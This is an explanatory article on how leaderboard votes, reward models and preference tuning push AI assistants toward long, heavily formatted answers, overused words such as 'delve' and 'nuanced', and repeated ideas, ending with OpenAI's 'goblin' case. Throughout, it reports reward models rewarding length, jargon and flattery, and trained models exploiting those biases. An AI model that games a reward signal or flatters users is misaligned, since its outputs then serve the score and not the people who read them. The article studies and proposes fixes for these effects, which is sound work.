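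Some of the French results suggest that formatting wins votes partly because it is useful. Code blocks were associated with winning when people asked for code (+13.1%) and with losing when they asked for a piece of writing (−6.1%). Voters who liked formatting only for its looks would have no reason to treat the two tasks differently. This evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers sorted prompts into tasks with rough keyword rules and about a third fitted no category. Other results are harder to explain by usefulness. The advantage of bold type was largest on politics (+63.7%) and smallest on education (+15.0%), although a learner seems at least as likely to benefit from highlighted key terms. But the estimates for some subjects are imprecise.

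Experiments that change the style and keep the content are more informative. When Bharadwaj and colleagues compared pairs rewritten in this way, human judges on average leaned slightly against features such as length, lists and flattery. This suggests that much of the advantage longer answers have in arena votes comes from their content, although people asked to judge a pair of texts may read more carefully than visitors to a website.

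Style control also makes the same adjustment for length to every model. Model A might use 300 extra tokens for a worked example that clears up the user's confusion, while model B uses 300 to restate the question. The regression deducts the same amount from both, so it underrates A and may overrate B. β also still includes the effects of features that nobody counted, so the adjusted score does not isolate a model's "substance", although people often read it that way.

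There is still a good case for adjusting for style, because developers watch these rankings. Without the adjustment, they can raise a model's rank by adding length and bold type, whether or not users benefit. Under style control, padding an answer helps little, while making it more accurate at the same length still improves the rank. This argument holds even if some of the formatting was useful, because it concerns how developers will respond to the ranking. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings, so that readers can see how much a model's place depends on its presentation.

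They also call for an experiment that varies the formatting of identical text, which LMSYS said in 2024 it hoped to run. This should not be difficult, since a site could remove the Markdown for a randomly chosen half of its visitors, who would see the same words without bold type or headers. The French site has already randomised how quickly responses appear.

### Style control at Arena today

Arena now applies style control to its main text ranking and keeps a separate ranking without it. Its public dataset of all past rankings includes both versions for text, images that users upload, web search and documents, but only one version for coding and for generating images and video.

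In August 2025, Arena stopped adjusting its search ranking for style by default and returned to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, after noticing that style had different effects there than in ordinary chat. Someone searching may want a long answer with many sources. A month earlier, LMArena had found that the style coefficients for text were fairly stable over time. The data it released at the time list token and Markdown counts as the inputs for style control, so the standard adjustment apparently did not cover tone or emojis.

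Arena has since used the same technique to correct for other biases. Since March 2026, it has turned 10% of ordinary one-model chats into comparisons, much as ChatGPT does, and in May it began to count those votes. Arena found two biases in them that it described as new. People favoured the response on the left, and models did better if their developer had also made the model used earlier in the chat. Arena added a term for each bias to the regression. The left-hand advantage may come from people who want to continue their chat and pick the response they read first. On compar:IA, where people arrive intending to compare, the first of the two responses won 49.9% of the time.

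These corrections are easier to defend than the one for length. Appearing on the left does not make a response more useful, so Arena can subtract that advantage without losing anything of value.

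## Lists, bold text and emojis: from small bias to trained habit

Arena votes show which formats tend to win, but not how training on such choices changes a model. With open models, researchers can change one detail of the comparison data, train a model on the altered data, and count the lists and bold passages in its responses. These experiments help separate two reasons an assistant may overuse a format: raters may like it, or the reward model may favour it more than the raters did.

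### What people and GPT-4 favoured

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) first examined about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena and about 170,000 comparisons from AlpacaEval, a test in which GPT-4 judges other models' responses against its own. The table shows how many responses contained each format.

| Format | Preferred by people | Rejected by people | Preferred by GPT-4 | Rejected by GPT-4 |
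|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists | 38.8% | 31.7% | 61.7% | 50.0% |
| Bold | 7.6% | 4.5% | 42.8% | 16.8% |
| Exclamation marks | 18.5% | 15.8% | 23.3% | 21.8% |
| Links | 1.2% | 1.1% | 1.6% | 1.3% |
| Emojis | 0.7% | 0.6% | 2.0% | 1.4% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that people and GPT-4 both favour lists and bold text, GPT-4 more strongly, and that only GPT-4 favours emojis and links. The large gap for bold may partly come from the design of AlpacaEval, where every comparison includes a GPT-4 response. If those responses use a lot of bold and are also better than most of their rivals, bold will seem to be the reason they win.

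To isolate the effect of each format, the researchers took responses that used it and made copies without it, which gave them 200 pairs per format that were otherwise identical. The next table shows how often GPT-4 and four open preference models favoured the formatted version, counting a tie as half. A model with no preference would score 50%.

| Judge | Bold | Lists | Emojis | Links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
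| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 87.3% |
| Pairwise-model-Llama-3-8B | 97.0% | 93.5% | 70.5% | 84.8% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 27.0% |
| FsfairX-Llama-3-8B | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 64.5% |
| OffsetBias-RM-Llama-3-8B | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% | 62.0% |

All five favoured bold, but they differed widely on emojis. FsfairX's low figure for emojis matches its training data, in which emojis were slightly rarer in preferred responses (0.49%) than in rejected ones (0.61%). OffsetBias is FsfairX after further training to remove other biases. That training weakened its preference for bold and strengthened its preference for lists.

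Formatting could also reverse a judgement about content. Two models gave the same correct answer when asked how long a shadow a 60-metre building casts with the sun 22° above the horizon. GPT-4 preferred the response with the more rigorous working, but switched to the other response when the researchers added bold type to it.

These high percentages show the direction and consistency of a model's bias, but not how much formatting affects its score. When two responses are otherwise identical, a reward model that always adds the same tiny bonus for bold will favour bold in 100% of pairs. The percentages also can't show whether the models are more biased than people, because no people judged these pairs.

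### Where reward models go further than people

Bharadwaj and colleagues did ask people to compare responses, using the pairs mentioned earlier, which differ mainly in one feature. A language model told to lengthen a response also changes its wording in other ways, so comparing the original with the rewrite would mix the effect of length with the effect of those other changes. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o rewrite each response to add the feature, then rewrite that version to remove it. Both texts in a pair come from GPT-4o, so its other effects on the wording largely cancel out.

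| Feature | What the altered version has | Reward models favoured it | People favoured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | Lists in place of prose | 89.5% | About as often |
| Length | More words | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Vagueness | Many broad claims, few specifics | About 61% | Less often |
| Jargon | Technical terms | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Flattery | Agreement with the user's view | Slightly less often than people | About 50% |

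People did prefer lists, although on average they leaned slightly against the five features. For length and jargon, most people chose the plainer version, while the reward models favoured the altered one much more often than people did. The reward models favoured flattery about as often as people did, but their choices differed from the human majority's on 40.6% of pairs.

Some of this disagreement comes from noise in the human verdicts, since individual judges agreed with each other only 72% to 86% of the time, depending on the feature. The evidence on vagueness is also weaker, because the researchers judged those pairs themselves.

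The exaggeration may come from the training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the comparisons behind these reward models. When only one response used jargon, the original annotators chose that response 54.4% of the time. Perhaps the responses with jargon were often more expert in other ways, since people mostly rejected jargon when it was the only difference. A reward model trained on the original comparisons can learn to score jargon itself higher.

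### How little biased data is enough

Zhang and colleagues tested how many biased comparisons it takes to give a reward model a format bias. They started with UltraFeedback, a public dataset of responses scored by GPT-4, and removed every example that contained bold or lists. They then added pairs of responses that differed only in formatting, with the formatted one marked as preferred. The table shows how often the resulting reward models favoured formatting in the test on otherwise identical pairs.

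| Biased pairs added | Favoured bold | Favoured lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The dataset had at most 71,600 pairs, so 0.7% is no more than about 500. So few pairs probably had such an effect because the two responses in each added pair had the same words, which left only the format to explain the label, and because no other example showed a formatted response losing. Ordinary comparison data contains many examples of formatted responses losing, so 500 biased pairs would probably do less there. The result still shows that a bias can come from a part of the data too small for a developer to notice.

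Formatting can even predict the label when nobody has expressed a preference. To avoid the cost of judging, some developers take responses from a large model and a small one and simply count the large model's response as preferred. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, work out how well a single format then predicts the label:

`accuracy = 1/2 + 1/2 · |p_large − p_small|`

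Here p_large and p_small are the shares of each model's responses that use the format. If the large model uses bold in 60% of its responses and the small one in 10%, someone who looks only for bold type can identify the "preferred" response 75% of the time. More data from the same two models does not reduce the bias.

On maths questions, a simple classifier that saw only formatting, not length, separated preferred from rejected responses with a score of 83% for one pair of models and 100% for another, where chance would give 50%. Curci and colleagues then trained a small model, OLMo2-1B, on data from several such pairs. Its average benchmark score hardly changed (−0.1 points), whereas training on the original data, which came from many models and a judge, raised it by 4.8 points. For three of the four models they tried, using responses from nine models without a judge gave better results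 than using single pairs. They did not vary the formatting, so the evidence that formatting caused the poor results is indirect.

### From scores to habits

Zhang and colleagues next used a reward model with both injected biases to train a version of Llama 3 that had learned only from example answers. They tried direct preference optimization (DPO) in a single round, DPO in three rounds with new responses from the updated model each time, and PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

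| Model | Responses with bold | Responses with lists |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference tuning | 0.4% | 27.0% |
| DPO, one round | 4.2% | 44.8% |
| DPO, three rounds | 26.9% | 55.6% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% |

All three methods used the same number of prompts, about 60,000, yet repeated rounds of DPO produced over six times as much bold as a single round. The researchers had the model write five responses to each prompt and trained on the best and the worst. If 0.37% of responses contain bold, then by a rough calculation only about 2% of prompts yield even one response with it, so the reward model has few chances to reward bold. Once the rate reaches 10%, about 41% of prompts yield one. Each round makes bold more common, so the next round has more chances to reinforce it. The same should hold for any habit that starts out rare and earns a higher score, including a favourite word.

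The researchers also measured a model that another team had trained from the same starting point, with an ordinary reward model and no injected pairs. That model used bold in 41.5% of its responses, so the experiment doesn't exaggerate what normal training can do, even though the injected data was artificial.

After three rounds of DPO, the trained model's length-adjusted win rate in AlpacaEval comparisons also rose from 10% to 33%, and its score on a set of school maths problems rose from 76.9% to 80.5%. Part of the first gain may come from formatting, because GPT-4 judges AlpacaEval and is biased towards bold text, but the maths score doesn't depend on a judge's preferences.

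Best-of-n sampling had a milder effect. The researchers tested it on Meta's finished chat version of Llama 3, which already used a lot of formatting. Using the same biased reward model to pick from 256 responses, instead of taking the first, raised the share of responses with bold from 42.8% to 51.9% and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%. Both shares also rose with the reward model trained without the injected pairs.

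As with agreement with the user, training can turn a moderate preference for lists into a near-universal habit even if the reward model doesn't exaggerate that preference. In the data that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, annotators chose the structured response 65.5% of the time when only one was structured. If lists alone caused this, an accurate reward model would give them a bonus of 0.64. At the optimum of the training formula, with β at 0.1, that bonus multiplies the odds of a list by about 600. A model that used lists in 10% of its responses would then use them in more than 98%, even though annotators chose the response without a list 34.5% of the time. Real training stops well short of this optimum, and a good reward model would learn that some questions don't call for a list.

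### Longer answers after training

The same process can make responses longer. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on three datasets, sorted the responses into groups of similar length, and measured how much the reward rose within each group. On questions that call for long factual answers, average length rose from 100 to 230 tokens, and only 2% of the gain in reward came from higher rewards among responses of similar length. On the other two datasets, the shares were 27% and 53%.

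They then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. On the factual questions, the resulting model beat the untrained one 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary training. Language models judged the answers and may be biased towards longer ones, which could account for part of the result.

Singhal and colleagues traced the problem mainly to the reward models. In their data, the longer response was preferred only slightly more often, yet on the factual questions the reward model's scores had a 0.72 correlation with length. The model had mostly learned to favor longer responses. When the researchers balanced the data so that longer responses won no more often than shorter ones, the correlation disappeared, but the model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing.

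Responses can still grow this much, depending on the reward model and the training. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, doubled Qwen3-8B's average response from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. When the reward was rescaled to discourage needless length, the average ended at 1,178 tokens, while the model's score on a chat benchmark rose from 77.2 to 92.8.

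### Correcting the reward model

Style control adjusts a ranking after people have voted. To change how an assistant writes, developers have to correct the score that trains it. Simply deleting biased examples works badly. When Zhang and colleagues deleted every pair that contained bold text or lists, they lost 57% of their data. This removed the bias but also made the reward model worse at recognising good answers.

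They had more success with a reward model that gives separate scores for quality and format. During training, their sum has to predict the recorded choices, while a penalty keeps the quality score from rising or falling with the amount of formatting. Developers can then discard the format score. This reduced the preference for bold from 89.0% to 50.5% and for lists from 92.5% to 53.0%. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, fell by about one point on ordinary chat and rose by nearly five on reasoning.

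Bharadwaj and colleagues instead added training pairs. They looked for comparisons in which neither response had a given feature, rewrote the rejected response to add it, and kept the preferred response as the winner. The reward model was then trained on examples in which a vague or wordy response lost. With 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature, its disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average, and its RewardBench scores hardly changed.

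The improvement was uneven. Disagreement fell by about 23 percentage points for vagueness and 17 for jargon, but by only 3 for length, which could be chance. For structure it rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, and for flattery from 40.6% to 44.4%. These increases could also be chance, but the researchers sensibly suggest that the added pairs overcorrected, because the reward models had not favoured either feature more than people did. A correction should bring a reward model closer to people's preferences, so it should leave a strong preference for lists in place.

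A newer method needs no retraining. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, edit only the last layer of a reward model, which turns its internal representation of a response, a long list of numbers h, into a score:

`r = w · h + b`

For each of seven features, such as length, formatting and sycophancy, they find the direction C in which h tends to move as the feature increases. They then remove part of w along that direction:

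`w_new = w − λ · (w · C) / (C · C) · C`

With λ at 1, the score no longer rises or falls with the method's internal measure of the feature. The researchers choose λ separately for each feature and allow edits that lower accuracy on ordinary comparisons by up to two percentage points. For a new set of responses, the method selects the features that most affect the scores and combines up to four edits.

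One of their tests uses 1,000 pairs from Arena in which voters rejected a response that was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had at least as much Markdown. On average, five reward models agreed with the voters on only 32.8% of these pairs before editing and 50.8% after.

That first figure is hard to interpret as evidence of exaggeration because of how the researchers selected the pairs. Suppose people choose the longer response in 60% of similar pairs, for reasons that a reward model cannot detect in the text. The best possible predictor would always pick the longer response, and would score 0% on a test made up only of the other 40%. Any edit that weakens a preference for length will raise the score on such a test, even if it makes the reward model worse at predicting votes in general.

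The results on RM-Bench are more convincing because its labels record which response is correct. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains that RM-Bench's hard pairs match a plain, correct response with a wrong one that is more detailed or more heavily formatted. On the chat questions, the five reward models scored the correct response higher in only 26% of hard pairs. Editing raised this to 45%, which is still less than half.

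Liu and colleagues also trained two small models with GRPO, using one of these reward models before and after it was edited. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the small models' responses to 100 new prompts.

| Model and reward | Average words | Needlessly long | Quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 274 | 53% | 4.24 |
| Original reward model | 331 | 74% | 4.29 |
| Edited reward model | 285 | 58% | 4.53 |
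| Llama-3.2-3B, before training | 301 | 66% | 3.85 |
| Original reward model | 318 | 70% | 4.02 |
| Edited reward model | 291 | 55% | 4.01 |

The edit prevented most or all of the growth in length without lowering quality. Sycophancy also fell, but the judge found it in so few responses (8% and 11% with the original reward model, 4% and 3% with the edited one) that the size of the effect is uncertain.

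It is less clear whether one correction works for many reward models. *SteerRM* (2026) reports that reward models detect formatting, such as the asterisks that mark bold type, in similar ways in their early layers, so developers can reuse a fixed correction. Liu and colleagues found that the most useful correction varied with both the reward model and the kind of text. Both findings may be right, since formatting is easier to detect than sycophancy or confidence.

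Removing one bias can also strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with a penalty for each token it wrote. Its responses became shorter, as intended, but they also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy unchanged, so the penalty was responsible. The responses may have expressed more confidence because leaving out caveats saves tokens.

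Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of responses can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that has only moved the problem elsewhere. Developers have to train or select with the corrected reward and check the resulting responses for other changes. Of the 30 published corrections they surveyed, none reported enough evidence to show that it worked. Liu and colleagues went further than most by training models and checking them for sycophancy. They also had Claude Sonnet 5 look for unsupported confidence but report no figures for that check, so their models' shorter answers may still show unsupported confidence.

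## Word choice: the "delve" experiments

Preference tuning may change an assistant's vocabulary as well as its formatting. A verbal tic is a word or construction that a model uses far more often than people writing the same kind of text, and ChatGPT's best-known one is "delve". The frequency of "delves" in biomedical abstracts rose from 0.21 per million words in 2020 to 14.38 in early 2024. Tom Juzek, a computational linguist, and Zina Ward, a philosopher of science, ran two experiments to test whether raters prefer text containing such words.

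### The 2024 study in India

Juzek and Ward (2024) began *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* by searching PubMed, a public database of biomedical papers, for words that had become much more common since 2020 without an obvious reason such as the pandemic. They also had ChatGPT-3.5 write new versions of about 10,000 abstracts from 2020, working only from summaries. Twenty-one of the unexplained words, including "delve", "intricate" and "showcasing", were also significantly more common in ChatGPT's versions than in the originals.

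ChatGPT probably did not learn to use these words so often from ordinary text, because they were far rarer in the Wikipedia articles, news and research papers that Juzek and Ward checked. A popular theory is that "delve" comes from Nigerian English, which some raters may speak. Juzek and Ward searched a collection of texts from many English-speaking countries and found no variety of English in which the 21 words were especially common. But the collection had only about a million words for most varieties, which is very little text for measuring how often a rare verb is used.

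The experiment had 201 participants in India. They compared two ChatGPT abstracts of the same paper, one with several of the 21 words and one with none. After exclusions, 607 ratings remained. Participants slightly preferred the abstracts without the words, but the difference could be chance (p = 0.17). In half of the pairs, one abstract had "delve" in its first sentence, and participants chose the other abstract about 58% of the time. In the remaining pairs, they chose the abstract with the listed words about 52% of the time, which could also be chance.

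This left the question open. With 607 ratings, the margin of error is about four percentage points, so the study could easily miss a preference of 52% or 53%. The comparison was also unfair because the instructions required ChatGPT to use particular words. An abstract that has to include "surpasses" will probably be worse if nothing in the paper surpasses anything else. Juzek and Ward also suspect that some participants already knew "delve" as a sign of ChatGPT and distrusted it.

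### Llama before and after tuning

In their next study, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) compared two versions of Llama 3.2 3B, a small Meta model. The Base version was trained only to predict text, while the Instruct version was also trained with example answers and preference tuning. The researchers cut 9,853 PubMed abstracts from 2020 in half and had both versions continue from the first half. Each version produced more than two million words, and the researchers counted how often each word appeared.

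| Word | Base, per million words | Instruct, per million words |
|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 |
| generalizability | 2.4 | 78.5 |
| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 |
| secondly | 6.1 | 103.4 |
| radar | 0.6 | 16.4 |

The exact ratios are unreliable for the rarest words, since 0.6 per million is only one or two occurrences in all of Base's output. "Radar" is on the list only because several of the abstracts were about radar and Instruct repeated the word more often. But the general pattern is clear, since 813 of the 814 words that Instruct used significantly more than Base were also significantly more common in Instruct's text than in the real second halves of the abstracts.

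To find out whether people like these words, Juzek and Ward needed pairs of texts that differed in them. For each of 50 papers, they had Instruct write 500 abstracts from the same keywords, which avoided forcing particular words into the text. They kept abstracts of 90 to 110 words that contained none of the 21 words from the earlier study. They scored each remaining abstract by adding up how much the frequency of each of its words had risen from Base to Instruct, counting a rise of 1,000% as 1 point. One "revolutionize" added about 1.2 points, and one "nuanced" about 8.3.

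The researchers then paired the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring abstracts for each paper and kept the 30 length-matched pairs with the largest score gaps. The abstracts rich in such words averaged 7.2 points and 105 words, and the others averaged 1.7 points and 104 words.

### A preference of 52.4%

AI companies often hire raters in poorer countries, so Juzek and Ward recruited 400 participants in countries such as Kenya, Nigeria and the Philippines, where English is widely used. About 90% were in Africa. Each saw 20 of the pairs in random order, with the abstracts randomly placed left and right. The researchers excluded 187 people, most of them for failing attention checks, which left 4,039 ratings. Raters chose the abstract with more of the words that Instruct favours 52.4% of the time.

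The main statistical test puts the probability of a difference this large arising by chance below 1%. But it treats every rating as independent, even though each person rated many pairs and about 135 people rated each pair. A second analysis accounts for this and gives the same average, but the published test of that average shows only that it is above zero, not that it is above 50%. The figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval from roughly 49% to 56%. Because this interval includes 50%, the study makes a small preference likely but does not firmly establish it.

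Judging from the overall figures, "nuanced" appeared in about eight of the 30 pairs. Participants chose the word-rich abstract in those pairs only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% in the rest. So participants, if anything, disliked the word with the largest increase in the whole study. Perhaps they recognised it as typical of AI, as others may have recognised "delve", while the raters who helped train Llama worked earlier and had no such association. But Juzek and Ward noticed this pattern only after collecting the data and say it needs confirmation.

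### How a small preference could become a habit

If raters do have a preference of 52.4%, training could turn it into a much larger difference in what the model writes. The following calculation is an illustration, not a measurement. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the win rate corresponds to this gap in reward:

`ln(0.524 / 0.476) = 0.096`

The formula for ideal training then multiplies the odds of the favoured kind of response by exp(0.096/β). With β at 0.05, the factor is about 6.8. If 5% of the starting model's responses were rich in such words, training would raise that share to about 26%. With β at 0.1, the value Meta used for Llama 3, the factor is 2.6 and the share rises to about 12%.

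The calculation assumes that the reward model learns exactly this gap, that the two kinds of response are otherwise equally good, and that training reaches the optimum. The starting share of 5% is invented. The 52.4% comes from pairs that the researchers selected for their large difference in vocabulary, so a single word would probably matter less in an ordinary pair.

Even with these generous assumptions, one round of training would not explain the increases in the table. "Underscore" became 29 times as common, which, with β at 0.1, would require a win rate of about 58% for responses containing the word. Repeated training makes the theory more plausible, because the factors multiply if each round starts from the model the last one produced. Over six such rounds, a win rate of 51.4% would be enough.

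Meta tuned Llama 3 in six rounds, and part of its method carries habits from one round to the next. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, a recent version of the model wrote 10 to 30 responses to a prompt, the reward model picked the best, and Meta used those as example answers in further training. Any bias in the reward model toward certain words could therefore affect both the examples and the preference tuning. NVIDIA's *llama 3.2 3b for Nv IGI SDK*, which describes the small model that Juzek and Ward used, lists the same steps over several rounds.

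### Why raters miss repetition

A rater who reads that some results "underscore the need for further research" has no reason to object, because "underscore" is used correctly and may even make the abstract sound more professional. Overuse only becomes apparent across many responses, and a rater sees only two in each comparison. The reward model has the same limitation. It scores one response to one prompt at a time, so it doesn't lower the score when the same word appears in many other responses.

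A word that raters slightly liked may irritate regular users by the third time they see it. Suppose, as in the example above, that a word appears in 5% of an assistant's answers before training and 26% afterwards. Someone who reads ten answers has about a 1% chance of seeing it in three or more of them before training, and a 50% chance afterwards.

Pooling many responses shows how large such differences can be. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, had GPT-4.1 mini complete 100,000 half-sentences from English news. A form of "emphasize" appeared near the start of 5,180 of its completions and 16 of the human originals. In *Antislop* (2025), a comparison of 67 models with human writing, "flickered" was among the 120 most overused words for 98.5% of the models, though a rater would not find a single story with a flickering candle odd.

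In principle, comparisons inside a product could correct a tic, because the people choosing are regular users who may be tired of it and vote against it, as the participants who avoided "delve" did. But a user can vote against a word only if the other response doesn't contain it. If 90% of responses contain a tic, only 18% of randomly drawn pairs will have one response with it and one without, so most comparisons will provide no information about it. A developer can address the problem more directly by counting words across many responses. Meta took a similar approach to excess apologies in its training data.

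### Other explanations for the overused words

Juzek and Ward attribute the differences between Base and Instruct mainly to preference tuning, because none of the other differences is known to cause overuse. That is a weak reason to rule the others out. Instruct was also trained on many example answers, most of them written by earlier models, and it could have copied their vocabulary. A better test would compare how two versions of a model continue the same abstracts, one trained only on example answers and one that then went through preference tuning. Juzek and Ward suggest OLMo, an open family of models, as a good option for future work, and its developers publish versions from each training stage.

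The comparisons could also be responsible even if raters don't prefer particular words. Raters could choose responses for another merit, such as accuracy, and the reward model could learn to give higher scores to the vocabulary that tends to come with it, as may have happened with jargon. Juzek and Ward's pairs can't separate the two explanations, because Instruct wrote each abstract from scratch and the versions may differ in more than a few words. Juzek and Ward found no clear confounding pattern when they read the pairs, but acknowledge that constructions such as "not X but Y" might accompany the words and influence the ratings.

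The high exclusion rate of 46.8% also makes it hard to apply the result to real raters. If a company kept careless raters in its data and half of all its raters clicked at random, the 52.4% would shrink to 51.2%, and the factor in the example with β at 0.05 would fall from 6.8 to 2.6. But hurried raters may judge by impressive words because they don't have time to check the content, which would make the preference stronger. Juzek and Ward excluded people who read too fast, so they may have removed some of the behaviour they were looking for.

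Their participants also earned more than commercial raters, at about $15 an hour. The Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters* puts commercial pay for such work at less than $2. The participants judged scientific abstracts, which few of Meta's raters are likely to have done, since about 82% of the comparisons behind Llama 3 concerned general English. A preference for "generalizability" would have to carry over from other formal writing. Ward pointed out in Science Friday's *‘Delving’ Into The ‘Realm’ Of AI Word Choice* (2025) that companies do not publish who their raters are.

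Raters' tastes may not match those of the people who later read the text. Juzek and Ward note that raters tend to be young and to live in the Global South, while complaints about "delve" have come mainly from the Global North. Nearly all the overused words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT, so models may be speeding up a change that younger people had begun. On this view, the training worked as intended, but it fitted the models to the raters' tastes rather than to those of the readers who complain.

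The tics also appear in other languages. Juzek found that verbs meaning "emphasize" were among the most overused words in 24 of 34 languages, including Finnish, Turkish and Chinese. Preferences learned from mostly English feedback could spread to words with similar meanings in other languages, but so could patterns learned from mostly English training text. Companies' own choices seem to matter too. In English, GPT-4.1 mini's ranking of overused words correlated strongly with Anthropic's Claude Haiku's (0.85) but much less with Google's Gemini's (0.46).

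### Typicality bias

Assistants also repeat ideas. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, asked a model for a joke about cars five times and got the same pun about a fork in the road each time. They attribute this partly to typicality bias, raters' tendency to prefer familiar and predictable text. Psychologists have long found that people like things more after repeated exposure and are more likely to judge a statement true if it is easy to read.

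As a measure of how typical a response is, Zhang, Yu and colleagues use the probability that a base model gives to it. They split the reward into the true quality of the response and a bonus for typicality, with a weight α:

`r(x,y) = r_true(x,y) + α · log π_ref(y|x)`

Putting this reward into the formula for ideal training gives:

`π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(x,y) / β)`

When several responses are equally good, the exponent determines how strongly training favors the ones the starting model already gave most often. Suppose the starting model tells three equally funny jokes 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. With an exponent of 3, the shares become 78%, 17% and 5%. In this way, raters who only slightly prefer the familiar joke could produce a model that rarely tells another.

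To estimate α, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of responses that human raters had given the same score for correctness. The raters had scored each response separately rather than side by side. The more typical response tended to score higher for helpfulness, and α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the base model. In four other datasets, the preferred response was also the more typical one in about 54% to 62% of pairs, though in one of these datasets GPT-4 made the judgments.

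The estimate shows a real association, but a clearly written response may be both more typical and more helpful, even when two responses are equally correct. With α at 0.57 and β at 0.1, the exponent would be 6.7, but this is too high because the researchers estimated α from the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the total for the whole response. The corrected exponent is about 1.3 for a joke of 20 tokens and about 1.03 for an answer of 200 tokens. Typicality bias of this size would narrow a model's choice of jokes somewhat, but it could not by itself make long answers nearly identical.

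Typicality bias also doesn't readily explain "nuanced" or "underscore". Base hardly ever used these words, so a bonus for text that a base model is likely to produce should usually favour more common alternatives. Typicality bias explains repeated ideas better than it explains unusual vocabulary.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, found a similar split between ideas and words in Olmo 3, a recent model in the OLMo family. They had each version write 16 responses to the same prompt and measured how much the responses differed in meaning. By the end of training, most of the variety in meaning was gone, while the variety of words and phrases had stayed stable or increased. The table shows how each stage changed the variety of meaning, as a percentage of the base model's.

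| Version of Olmo 3 | Example answers | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

In both versions, the example answers account for the largest loss of variety. This is evidence against blaming comparisons alone, although the stages are hard to separate completely because Instruct's training began from a Think model that had already lost much of its variety. The preference tuning in this experiment also reveals little about human taste, because many of its pairs set a stronger model's response against a weaker one's, and GPT judged others.

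Prompting can recover some of the lost variety. When Zhang, Yu and colleagues asked a model for five jokes about cars along with the probability of each, it produced five different jokes. In creative writing, this kind of prompt recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity.

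## Goblins, teasers and "not X but Y" in ChatGPT

Juzek and Ward could only compare finished models and infer which part of the training had changed their vocabulary. The company that trains a model can find out more, because it has the training data and the scores of individual responses. OpenAI used such records to find out why ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins. It has not published a comparable explanation for two other habits that users complain about: ending an answer with a teaser for the next one, and describing things as "not X but Y".

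### A reward that favoured goblins

OpenAI first clearly saw the pattern in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026), users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company checked the model's responses for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include both words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. Neither increase seemed especially alarming at the time.

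Both words became much more frequent with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at where they appeared. One of ChatGPT's optional personalities, "Nerdy", had an instruction to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". On average, a Nerdy response used the word about 78 times as often as other responses did.

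The instruction explains part of this, but goblins also seemed to increase from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected the training. With help from its coding agent, Codex, it took responses that a model had written during reinforcement learning and compared the scores of those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with the scores of responses to the same task that contained neither. Comparing responses to the same task kept tasks that naturally call for goblins, such as writing a fantasy story, from distorting the result. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score responses with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

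That percentage is a share of datasets, so it does not show how large the bonus was. OpenAI does not give the number of datasets, but it must be at least 21, because no smaller number yields 76.2%. With exactly 21, the signal would have favoured creatures in 16, which would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. OpenAI singled out this signal after seeing the results, which makes a chance finding more likely, but the usage figures had already pointed to the same personality. The creature responses may have scored higher because they were also more playful in other ways, but training would still have reinforced the goblins.

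OpenAI does not say that this reward came from human comparisons. It could have come from a reward model trained on people's choices, or from a language model that graded responses against a written description of the personality. The case shows how a style spreads once training rewards it, but it is not evidence that raters preferred responses that mentioned goblins.

### How the goblins spread

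OpenAI applied the reward only to responses written under the Nerdy prompt. But as the words "goblin" and "gremlin" became more common in those responses, they increased by nearly the same proportion in responses written without the prompt. The same model writes in every personality, so training that makes a word more likely in one can make it more likely in the others.

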